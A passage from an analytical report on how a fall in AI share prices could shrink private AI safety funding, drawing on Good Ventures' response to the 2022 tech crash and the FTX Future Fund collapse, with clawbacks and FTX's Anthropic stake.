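| Safety teams at AI companies | Unknown | Not counted | Sales and new investment | 0 to 1.5 |
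| Government institutes | Unknown | Not counted | Mostly taxes | 0 to 0.3 |

With these figures, a 40% fall in AI shares would cut private safety funding by 16% to 44%, or roughly $300 million to $810 million a year.

The estimated cut depends most on Coefficient Giving. Raising its sensitivity from 0.5 to 1 adds $200 million to the cut, about 40% of the gap between the low and high estimates. Its main donors lost heavily when technology shares fell in 2022, and Benjamin Todd wrote in *AI stocks could crash* that he believed their foundation, Good Ventures, still held shares in Meta. Newer investments should not add to the risk because, by default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate any stake they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would bear some of the losses in an AI slump.

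The percentages in the table are approximate for other reasons too. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers every kind of catastrophic risk, so less than that will go to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of SFF's money went to AI. But Moskovitz also supplied about $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, so the field depends on him for more of its funding than Coefficient Giving's 54%.

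The OpenAI Foundation has the widest range of possible cuts because almost all its wealth is in one AI company, but it spends very little of that wealth. Its expected safety grants are about 0.15% of the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025. If its holdings fell by 40%, the foundation would still have about $100 billion and could easily maintain its grants. But it would need cash to pay them, and a slump is a bad time to sell shares in a private company.

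These figures don't yet include most of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised. Suppose the founders' gifts add $590 million a year, as in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 1 to 1.5. A 40% market fall would then cut the total by 22% to 48%. That is a larger percentage, but even after a 48% cut the field would have about $1.3 billion left, compared with $1 billion if the founders had given nothing. So more Anthropic money makes safety budgets less stable without making the field poorer, provided groups don't spend as though the money were certain.

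### Money that looks independent of AI

An AI company pays its internal safety team with money from sales and investors rather than donations. Most large labs spend heavily on new models, and a lower valuation makes it harder to raise that money. A company short of money might protect its safety team or cut it first, and outsiders have little basis for predicting which.

Companies also support outside research. Nvidia, for example, has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to safety and security research in the UK. If a slump left data centres with spare capacity, the price of computing might fall, which would help groups that rent it.

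Government money is safer from a fall in AI valuations, at least at first. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers. Public budgets could also tighten later. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warned in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that high debts leave governments much less room to respond to a shock than they once had.

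Donors who made their money in cryptocurrency may do little to diversify the field's funding. Todd expected crypto and other speculative investments to fall at the same time as AI shares, since investors who become more cautious tend to sell both.

Even a general foundation that owns the whole stock market would lose money. On 5 November 2026 an index of semiconductor shares fell by as much as 11.2% (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026), and the S&P 500 fell 4.4% in the same sell-off (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq 5.3%. These falls suggest a sensitivity of about 0.4 to 0.7 for a portfolio of only US shares, and less for one that also holds bonds.

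Astralis's guessed sensitivity is low because it accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. But even donors with no AI shares might give less after a crash. Todd worried that people would then dismiss AI safety advocates as alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. That would make it harder to pass laws and, quite possibly, to raise money.

### How large a fall to plan for

Central banks have been warning about AI share prices for more than a year. In 2025 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, warned that markets could turn suddenly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. By September 2026 its president, Christine Lagarde, was calling a correction entirely possible, though she said nobody could know when it would come, according to the Chinese financial report *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报* (金融界, 2026). In November the ECB warned of "extreme market concentration" in US technology companies,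 according to *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (Xinhua, 2026). The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee also raised AI as a risk to financial stability, according to *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (Central Banking, 2026).

Much of the concern is about how companies pay for data centres and chips. In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest in an AI lab that promises to spend the money on the chipmaker's products. Vamvakidis and Wu described 14 such deals since 2023, in which AI firms received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If the lab ran into trouble, the chipmaker would lose both a customer and part of its investment. A safety group with one donor at the lab and another at the chipmaker is therefore less diversified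 than it looks.

Borrowing adds to the danger. The Bank of England estimated that the debts and other commitments of the largest cloud companies exceed $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Adrian (2026) noted at an ECB conference that chips may become obsolete before the companies repay the loans used to buy them. He thought this was manageable as long as profits stayed strong.

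Markets have already had a small correction. Shares fell sharply in early November after US midterm voters backed limits on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028. By 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October peak. Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in value that week, though they later recovered part of this. If AI shares fell 10% and stayed there, the exposure table implies a cut of 4% to 11% in safety budgets, which most safety groups could absorb.

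Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on 10 November that the sell-off looked orderly and was not a pressing problem, according to 新浪网's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). Her job, however, is to protect the financial system. If AI shares dropped by 40% over a year without any bank failing, a central banker might reasonably call that orderly, even though safety groups could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

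**The case that prices are justified**

Vamvakidis and Wu acknowledged the exceptional earnings growth of the companies behind the AI boom. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, accepted that the valuations might eventually prove right. Todd argued that investors were still underestimating AI's long-term effects. He thought it quite plausible that AI software would earn more than $1 trillion a year by 2030, and he kept about half of his stock-market exposure in AI companies.

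But Todd also thought a crash was a serious possibility, and suggested that a single year without AI revenue doubling might start a sell-off. So a donor who is convinced that AI shares are cheap still needs to plan for a fall along the way.

A fall in AI valuations could be as severe as the one that followed the internet boom, when the Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not regain its peak until 2015, even though the internet became at least as important as its enthusiasts had predicted. In the three-source example, a fall of that size would end all giving by the Anthropic donors and cut the total by 73%. For the funders in the exposure table, the cut would be 32% to 82%. A two-year cash reserve would not have helped much in a slump that took 15 years to reverse.

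A crash of that size is unlikely in any one year. Todd calculated that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year, based on option prices that implied 60% volatility. A basket of AI shares is less volatile than a single company's shares. At 35% volatility, a similar calculation gives roughly a 10% chance that the basket will be at least 40% lower after a year. That is too likely for a group with five-year plans to ignore, since it will face the risk every year.

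### Why the cut arrives after costs have risen

Few funders change their grants as soon as prices fall. Some keep cash for bad years, and others base their giving on their average wealth over several years (the US 5% payout rule uses a one-year average). These practices soften a cut but can also make it harder to notice.

Suppose a fund gives away 5% of its average assets over the latest three years. Its assets grow from $100 million to $200 million and then $300 million over three years, then fall by 40% to $180 million and stay there. Its grants would be $10 million at the market's peak, $11.3 million in the year of the crash, $11 million the next year and $9 million the year after that. A safety group supported by this fund would get a larger grant during the crash and might keep hiring.

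Multi-year grants also make the cut uneven, because funders have already promised that money. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers. If funders have already promised half of next year's money and the total has to fall by 42%, the other half must fall by 84%. That cut would fall on new groups and on groups whose grants end that year.

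Safety organisations are meanwhile growing quickly:

- BlueDot went from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. It is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people.
- The research group FAR.AI announced a significant expansion after funders committed more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).
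- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Its largest gift from the same funder in 2025 was $8.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

These groups may have ample reserves, and donors who expect powerful AI soon want them to grow fast. But a group that grows while AI valuations are high risks still having to pay its higher costs after valuations fall.

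A hypothetical group spends $5 million in 2026. Its funders tell it to expect $10 million a year, so during 2027 it doubles its staff and signs a five-year lease for $1 million a year. AI shares then fall by 40%, and its income for 2028 is $5.8 million, 42% less than planned.

That is still more than the group spent in 2026. But it owes $1 million in rent, which leaves $4.8 million for staff and other expenses that now total $9 million. It has to cut that spending by almost half, so many of the people it has just recruited will lose their jobs. If it had stayed at its old size, it would have $800,000 to spare. Other safety groups would probably be making cuts at the same time, so the people it let go would find fewer openings in the field.

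### What data would settle the question

The most useful missing facts are how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is in technology shares and how quickly they change their giving when their wealth falls. The estimated cut to safety budgets from a 40% market fall is currently 16–44%. It would narrow to 16–33% if Coefficient Giving's sensitivity turned out to be 0.5, or to 27–44% if the sensitivity turned out to be 1.

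For the OpenAI Foundation, the main question is how much cash it has, because its shares are worth many times its present grants. It would also help to know what it funds, since by 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it said in June it was finalising. Longview, Macroscopic and the smaller funders could disclose roughly what fraction of their donors' money is in AI companies without naming them.

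The funders would also need to publish how much they have already promised for each future year, to show how much of a cut would fall on new and expiring grants. Among grantees, Epoch AI already lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its source and date. If the 20 largest safety groups did the same and added their reserves and fixed costs, a funder could work out which would run out of money first. Labs would have to disclose what they spend on their own safety teams before anyone could extend the estimate to the whole field.

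## Good Ventures and its dependence on Meta and Asana

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are AI safety's largest donors, and the assets behind their giving fell by about half during the 2022 crash in technology shares. Yet the organisation that advises them recommended more grants that year than in any earlier year. It explained in public updates where it cut and why, which offers some evidence of how the couple's giving responds to a loss.

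### From Facebook shares to safety grants

Moskovitz left Facebook, now Meta, in 2008 to start Asana, which makes project management software. He and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates and recommends grants, and the couple's money pays for them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive stressed in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that his organisation does not ultimately control their fortune.

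The couple have given away more than $5 billion. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that about 30% of the funder's money through 2022 went to AI safety, pandemic prevention and related work. Most of the rest went to global health, animal welfare and science.

Other donors now use Coefficient Giving too. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, with over $200 million coming from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, so the couple supplied roughly four fifths. If the same proportion holds for the safety grants that Coefficient Giving expects to make in 2026, the couple will provide about 45% of the private money in Manifund's list, including Moskovitz's gifts through SFF.

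### What the couple own

Good Ventures Foundation had $7.94 billion of assets in 2024, according to the tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It took in $1.51 billion that year and spent $377 million. The couple can't take back the foundation's assets, but they could still change their minds about giving away their personal wealth.

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put Moskovitz's fortune at $10 billion in the text and $20 billion in the headline. Adding the foundation's assets to the lower figure gives about $18 billion, so the headline figure may include money the couple have given to the foundation.

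Moskovitz held about 53% of Asana in 2025. Fortune valued the company at $3 billion, which makes his stake worth about $1.6 billion. His Meta stake is harder to estimate, because he is no longer an executive there and his stake is far too small for him to have to report his trades. In 2011 he owned about 2.3% of Facebook. The same fraction of Meta would have been worth $37 billion in November 2025, so he must have sold or given away most of his shares, even allowing for dilution. If the rest of his $10 billion net worth were all in Meta, he would own about 0.5% of the company.

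The losses of 2022 give a rough idea of how concentrated the assets were before the crash. Meta's stock fell 64% that year, Asana's fell 82%, and the S&P 500 lost about 18% including dividends. If the couple's other investments did as well as the S&P 500, they would have needed about 70% in Meta and none in Asana, or 42% in Meta and 20% in Asana, to lose half of the total. So the two companies probably made up well over half of the assets.

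This estimate is rough because the funder reports changes in its "available assets" without giving their total or listing what they include. The public figures also don't include the dates of Moskovitz's Meta share sales, the value of his private investments, or the amount of technology stock the couple own today.

### The crash and the grants

Meta's stock fell about 77% from its peak in September 2021 to its low in November 2022. Asana's fell about 90% from its own peak. The table uses year-end share prices and compares the funder's assets with their level at the end of 2021.

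| Year | Meta | Asana | Funder's assets | Grants recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $336 | $75 | starting level | about $400 million |
| 2022 | $120 | $14 | down almost half | over $650 million |
| 2023 | $354 | $19 | down a quarter to a third | over $750 million |
| 2024 | $586 | $20 | not published | probably under $700 million |

The 2024 figure follows from Berger's statement that giving grew by over 50% in 2025. The apparent dip may only reflect when the funder counted its multi-year grants.

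Giving rose throughout the crash, but by less than planned. The funder had aimed to double its 2021 grants to about $800 million in 2022 and triple them to about $1.2 billion by 2025. Its 2022 giving was roughly $150 million, or 19%, below the plan, while its assets were down 40% when it changed its plans in the middle of the year. That is a sensitivity of giving to assets of about 0.5, at the bottom of the range assumed earlier for Coefficient Giving.

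### Why GiveWell lost the most

The whole $150 million cut was to planned funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones to donors. In November 2021, Good Ventures (2021) promised these charities $300 million for that year and announced tentative plans to give them $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) lowered the 2022 figure to $350 million.

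| Year | Earlier plan | Amount committed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | $300 million |
| 2022 | $500 million | $350 million |
| 2023 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | | $100 million |
| 2025 | | $100 million |
| 2026 | $175 million | $1 billion |

Over 2022 and 2023, the funder promised GiveWell's charities $450 million instead of $1 billion, a cut of 55%. Its total giving reached record levels in the same two years.

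The funder sets a bar, the minimum good each dollar must do for a grant to qualify. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. When its assets fall, the funder can afford fewer grants and raises the bar.

Berger and Favaloro explained why a higher funding bar affects some charities much more than others. Suppose a bednet charity can use its first $10 million at 1,100x and its next $10 million at 1,000x, because the additional nets would go to a slightly less affected area. A research group can use its first $10 million at 2,000x but its next $10 million at only 500x, because there are few suitable scientists to hire. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the bednet charity loses half of its $20 million and the research group loses nothing.

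Much AI safety work resembles the research group, so a moderate fall in this funder's assets should affect it less than global health. Even so, the funder paused most new commitments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and community building in November 2022. Karnofsky (2023), then its co-chief executive, wrote in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff had ranked nearly all the grants in these areas from the previous 18 months, and that only about 55% of them by value would have passed the new bar.

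The pause lasted at most a couple of months, and Karnofsky expected funding for these areas to stay flat or rise. Berger later wrote that this funding hadn't increased much in 2023. A typical safety group that already had a grant could probably carry on, but new or weaker groups found it much harder to get money.

GiveWell had some warning and had been spending its earlier money slowly as a precaution. By August 2023, it expected about $250 million from the funder that year, $100 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025, with a one-in-four chance of only $5 million in each of the later years (GiveWell, *Responses to Board comments*, 2023). It still gave up its projection of raising $1 billion in 2025 (GiveWell, 2023).

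Announcing the $500 million plan may also have led other donors to give less to GiveWell. Berger felt partly responsible for GiveWell's funding gap in 2022, because some donors had held back after hearing how much Good Ventures planned to give.

### What share prices don't explain

The fall in assets explains the 2022 cut to GiveWell better than the larger cut that followed. In July 2022 the funder's assets were down 40% and its bar for global health was 1,100x to 1,200x. By October 2023 its assets were down only a third, but Open Philanthropy had raised the bar to just over 2,000x. Some of the increase may have been a delayed response to the low point in between, but most of it probably had other causes, since the assets were worth more than when the funder set the lower bar.

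One cause was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding AI safety and pandemic prevention, and Open Philanthropy had expected him to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. Berger estimated that the collapse cut expected future funding for these fields by more than half. The funder usually assumes a risk aversion of 1, which implies that this drop made an extra dollar there at least twice as valuable.

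FTX's failure contributed to the pause because many more projects, including former FTX grantees, needed support. But it also persuaded the funder to aim to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, leaving less for global health.

Open Philanthropy had also started new programmes, such as work on air quality in South Asia, that looked more cost-effective than its older ones. These would have raised its bar for funding even if Meta's stock had not fallen. GiveWell had attracted other large donors who could pay for its best projects.

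Higher interest rates probably mattered mainly through share prices. Open Philanthropy didn't list them as a separate reason for raising its bar for grants. US rates rose from near zero to more than 4% during 2022, which made investors less willing to pay for profits that companies might earn many years later. Meta's shares fell far more than the market, so rates can explain only part of their fall.

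The couple's preferences later changed. In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. One was research on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz mainly cited his limited time and energy, along with the harm some grants could do to the wider movement's reputation. Meta's stock was well above its 2021 year-end price by then, so a grantee can lose funding even when its donor is getting richer.

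### Recovery and new concentration

Good Ventures' available assets rose about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). If the funder measured its assets the same way throughout, they were back at or slightly above their level at the end of 2021. Meta's stock nearly doubled between the end of 2021 and December 2025.

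Several things could explain the gap. The couple had given away billions of dollars, Asana had not recovered, and Moskovitz had gradually sold Meta shares to diversify. He missed the rebound on any shares he sold near the bottom, and Meta's price almost tripled during 2023. Diversifying after a crash still protects a donor from the next one, but if the stock recovers, it costs much more than diversifying beforehand.

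In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion and halved its global health bar to about 1,000x, mainly because it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in future years. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) warned that much of this money depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

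Coefficient Giving did not name the assets, but an obvious candidate is the Anthropic stake that the couple moved into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard. The size of the stake is not public.

The transfer does not reduce concentration risk, because the nonprofit will have less to give if the stock falls before it sells the shares. The transfer may also have made the couple's giving more dependent on AI than when Meta was their main holding.

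In 2021, rising assets also encouraged Good Ventures to announce much larger gifts to GiveWell. The new promise is safer for grantees in one respect, because Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a one-off increase, whereas the 2021 plan encouraged GiveWell to expect $500 million a year and expand accordingly.

### Why the losses slowed giving without ending it

In 2021 the funder was spending well below what it could afford, so it could lose half its assets and still increase its grants. Karnofsky calculated that if investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder can spend 8% of its starting capital every year for about 20 years. The table applies the same method to a funder with an illustrative $20 billion and to one that has lost half that amount.

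| Yearly grants | How long $20 billion lasts | How long $10 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | indefinitely | indefinitely |
| $650 million | indefinitely | 30 years |
| $1.2 billion | 37 years | 11 years |

After the loss, this funder could keep giving at its 2022 level for decades, but the planned increase to $1.2 billion would use up its money in 11 years. So it makes sense that the real funder kept increasing its grants but dropped its targets for 2024 and 2025.

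Earlier promises also protected Open Philanthropy's own global health programmes. About three quarters of their projected spending for 2024 came from budgets that Open Philanthropy had already promised to its grantmakers, so GiveWell, whose funding was easier to change, absorbed more of the cut.

The couple were also lucky that Meta's stock regained its 2021 year-end price within two years. The Nasdaq took 15 years to recover from the crash of 2000. If Meta's stock had stayed near $120, the funder would probably have had to make deeper cuts once its existing commitments ran out.

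The same donors may be less able to absorb another crash. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, meaning they would soon be giving fast enough to use up their fortune. A funder that already spends as much as it can afford has to cut its grants roughly in proportion to its losses. A sensitivity near 1 therefore looks more realistic now for the couple's total giving than the 0.5 of 2022.

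Safety grants might fall by less if the funder still regards AI safety as urgent, because it could first let the extra $825 million for GiveWell lapse. In 2022 its assets fell just as ChatGPT was drawing public attention to AI, which strengthened the case for safety work. But a slump caused by disappointing AI progress could reduce both the couple's wealth and their reasons for spending it on safety.

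## What the collapse of FTX did to safety funding

Moskovitz and Tuna's losses in 2022 slowed the growth of AI safety's largest funder. In November of that year, another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, closed within a week. It relied on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, and when his cryptocurrency exchange failed, some safety groups lost grants the fund had promised them, and others had to return money they had already received.

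### Nine months of grants

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. About $20 million of that, or 15%, went to AI.

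| Who chose the grants | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside "regrantors" | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |

The fund set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors, giving each a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. More than half of the AI money went out this way, often to individuals. One researcher was to get $42,600 for salary and computing. This was a quick way to find new people, but someone living on a grant that size has no reserves if the next payment doesn't come.

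*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that AI safety's share had reached about $32 million by August. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023, so for a few months the new fund was probably giving faster than the field's largest donor does in some years. Neither estimate shows how much had reached grantees.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was FTX's for-profit investment in Anthropic.

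The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

### Why the fortune disappeared so quickly

Cook and Corlouer had counted on $17 billion from Bankman-Fried. He owned roughly half of FTX, which investors had valued at $32 billion in January 2022, so his stake accounted for about $16 billion of the $17 billion on paper. The investors had bought only a small part of the company, and nobody had offered to buy half of it at that price.

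He also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that held a lot of FTT, a token created by FTX. FTX and Alameda kept most of the tokens, so trades in the small remainder set the price for all of them. Suppose a company keeps 90 million tokens and the public trades the other 10 million at $25. The company's tokens are worth $2.25 billion on paper, but to sell even a tenth of them, it would have to find buyers for 9 million tokens, nearly as many as the public already owns.

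In early November 2022 the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token lost most of its value within days. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't pay them all because Alameda had been using the money. The shares and the token both depended on people trusting FTX, though they had looked like separate assets.

The fund's income was never secure either. FTX had publicly promised to give 1% of its fees to charity. Based on its 2021 revenue of about $1 billion, that was worth around $10 million a year, a tenth of the Future Fund's planned minimum spending. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, the bankruptcy estate alleges that most of the charitable money came from Alameda and had been mixed with customers' deposits there.

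### What could happen again with lab shares

FTX's donors were dishonest, and their wealth was also concentrated in one business. Only the concentration applies directly to funding from lab shares. If FTX had been honest and a slump in cryptocurrency had cut its value by 80%, the Future Fund would have had to shrink drastically, but it could have kept making some grants, and its grantees would have kept the money they already had. The fraud made the loss total and put past grants at risk too.

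A donor with Anthropic shares is in a much better position than Bankman-Fried was. The company has real customers and publishes accounts, and its stock trades every day. A large fall in that stock would probably resemble Good Ventures' losses in 2022 more than the collapse of FTX.

But the Future Fund also promised money before anyone had turned the underlying wealth into cash, as lab employees do when they make pledges during a lockup. The fund was growing very fast and hoped to go from nothing to $1 billion in its first year, so it had none of the slack that protected Good Ventures' grants in 2022.

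### The grantees and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse contributed to its pause on new safety grants by leaving it with many more applicants to choose from, according to Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. A safety group that FTX had never funded could therefore lose a grant because of the collapse. A list of each funder's investments wouldn't show this form of correlation.

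During the pause, Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments, continued to consider urgent requests, and offered money where a sudden funding gap would seriously damage its main grantees' work.

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and groups affected by the Future Fund's collapse. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications because it would apply its usual standards, though it would take the benefits of continuity into account. It later reported $753,162 in grants to help individuals change careers or plans, excluding its support for organisations.

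Donors disagreed about how much of the lost funding to replace. Some commenters on Open Philanthropy's announcement argued that each extra dollar should do an unusual amount of good, because money had suddenly become scarce while the researchers and their ideas were as good as before. Others replied that FTX had backed some projects that didn't deserve support, and suggested three-month grants to help people wind those projects down.

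*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* describes a review that ranked Open Philanthropy's recent grants along with some by FTX-linked funders. The results lend some support to both sides. Only about 55% of Open Philanthropy's grants would have passed its new bar, so it was now turning away work that it had recently thought worth paying for, as one would expect if money had become more valuable. The higher bar also means that replacing every FTX grant would have pushed out better projects.

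Some grantees were still dealing with cancelled projects and sudden budget gaps five months after the collapse, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. New funders appeared, including Lightspeed Grants, which was financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn. It aimed to give away $5 million in its first round, less than a sixth of what the Future Fund had given or promised to AI safety by August 2022.

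### How a clawback works

Grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. Suppose FTX gave a safety group $1 million in March 2022 and promised another $1 million for the following year. By November the group has spent $600,000. It loses the second grant, and the bankruptcy estate may demand the whole first grant back when the group has only $400,000 left, which could bankrupt the group even though it did nothing wrong.

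A clawback is a legal demand by a bankrupt estate for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. It is meant to share losses more fairly among the people the debtor owes. US law allows three main kinds of claim.

| Claim | Federal look-back period | What the estate must show | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days, or a year for insiders | An insolvent debtor paid an old debt, and the recipient got more than it would in a liquidation | The payment was routine, or the recipient later supplied something new |
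| Actual fraudulent transfer | Two years | The debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud creditors | The recipient acted in good faith and gave value in return |
| Constructive fraudulent transfer | Two years | The debtor was insolvent and got too little in return | The recipient gave fair value, or the gift qualifies for an exemption |

The estate can also use state law, which often has a four-year look-back period. The Future Fund operated for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the look-back periods for fraudulent transfer claims. Only payments from 13 August 2022 onwards fell within the 90-day period for preference claims, and those claims don't fit ordinary gifts well, because a gift doesn't repay a debt.

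Fraudulent-transfer law is a bigger danger for charities. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave the debtor something of value in return, and a charity usually gives its donor nothing. A researcher who earned a salary from the group is much safer, because they worked for the money.

FTX's estate had two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue, and that deadline passed in November 2024. Longterm Wiki's *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* notes that a letter demanding money doesn't extend it. Grantees that the estate had not sued by then were probably safe in the US unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad may have to wait longer. New Zealand, for example, has a six-year limit.

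The FTX estate sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI, three days before the deadline. Goodly had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 in October. It argued that the bankrupt companies had no claim to the money because it came from FTX's charitable foundation, which had not filed for bankruptcy.

The court rejected that argument in February 2026. The estate says that the money went from the bankrupt companies through the foundation to Goodly on the same day, and that the same insiders controlled all of them. The court also accepted that the donations could have furthered the fraud by making Bankman-Fried look generous and so encouraging others to invest in FTX or do business with it.

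The court dismissed a separate claim against Goodly for unjust enrichment, because the estate had given no reason to think that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. But this did not defeat the fraudulent-transfer claims. The ruling is preliminary, since at this stage a court has to treat the estate's allegations as true.

A charity can face a constructive fraudulent transfer claim even if the donor committed no crime. Suppose an engineer has borrowed so much against lab shares that, after the price falls, they owe more than they own. If they then give $200,000 to a safety group and go bankrupt within two years, their creditors may be able to recover part of the gift. Federal law exempts gifts by individuals of up to 15% of their gross annual income, or more if that fits their past giving. With an income of $500,000, the engineer could give $75,000 under this exemption. FTX's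 grantees couldn't rely on it for money that came from companies.

### Who gave the money back

Most of the nonprofits that repaid FTX money did so without a lawsuit. By May 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They expected that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it recovered, but many people with grants below $50,000 still received demand letters.

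| Recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | Repaid $26.8 million |
| Alignment Research Center | Said it would return $1.25 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Returned all its FTX money |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Sued for about $5 million |
| Goodly Labs | Sued for $685,000 |

Effective Ventures was the parent charity of several groups in the effective altruism movement, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. In a settlement, it repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, although a law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* explains that all the money came either from FTX or from donors who agreed to this use, so new donations did not pay for the settlement. According to an official report quoted in *habryka's Quick takes*, the British half of the charity returned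 about $4.2 million, which means the American half returned about $22.5 million.

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, said it decided to return its FTX money because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. A reader of the announcement by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, thought that returning the money was right both ethically and strategically. Repaying early avoids legal fees and years of doubt, but a group may return money that it could have kept. In January 2026 the FTX estate lost its attempt to recover a $650,000 employee bonus meant for charity, and Lever (2026) reported in *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute* that the estate would appeal.

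Open Philanthropy decided not to insure grantees against clawbacks. A commenter on its emergency programme said insurance might backfire, because creditors often don't bother to sue people who can't pay, but would have much more reason to sue grantees backed by a multibillion-dollar foundation.

### FTX's Anthropic stake

FTX's most valuable investment turned out to be Anthropic, whose employees are now among AI safety's most important potential donors. According to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), FTX paid $500 million for Anthropic shares at a $3.4 billion valuation, which implies a stake of about 15%. By February 2024, new share issues had diluted the stake to 7.84%, worth about $1.4 billion at Anthropic's $18 billion valuation.

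In March 2024 the FTX estate agreed to sell two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, Coinspeaker reported in *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2024). That price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, only 6% below the headline figure. MEXC's *FTX Sold SpaceX, Anthropic and Robinhood Stakes Too Early* (2026) puts the total proceeds at $1.3 billion, so the last third must have sold for a similar price per share.

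The table shows what the stake would have been worth later. Nobody outside the company can work out the dilution exactly, so the last column assumes that new shares would have reduced the stake by a third to a half.

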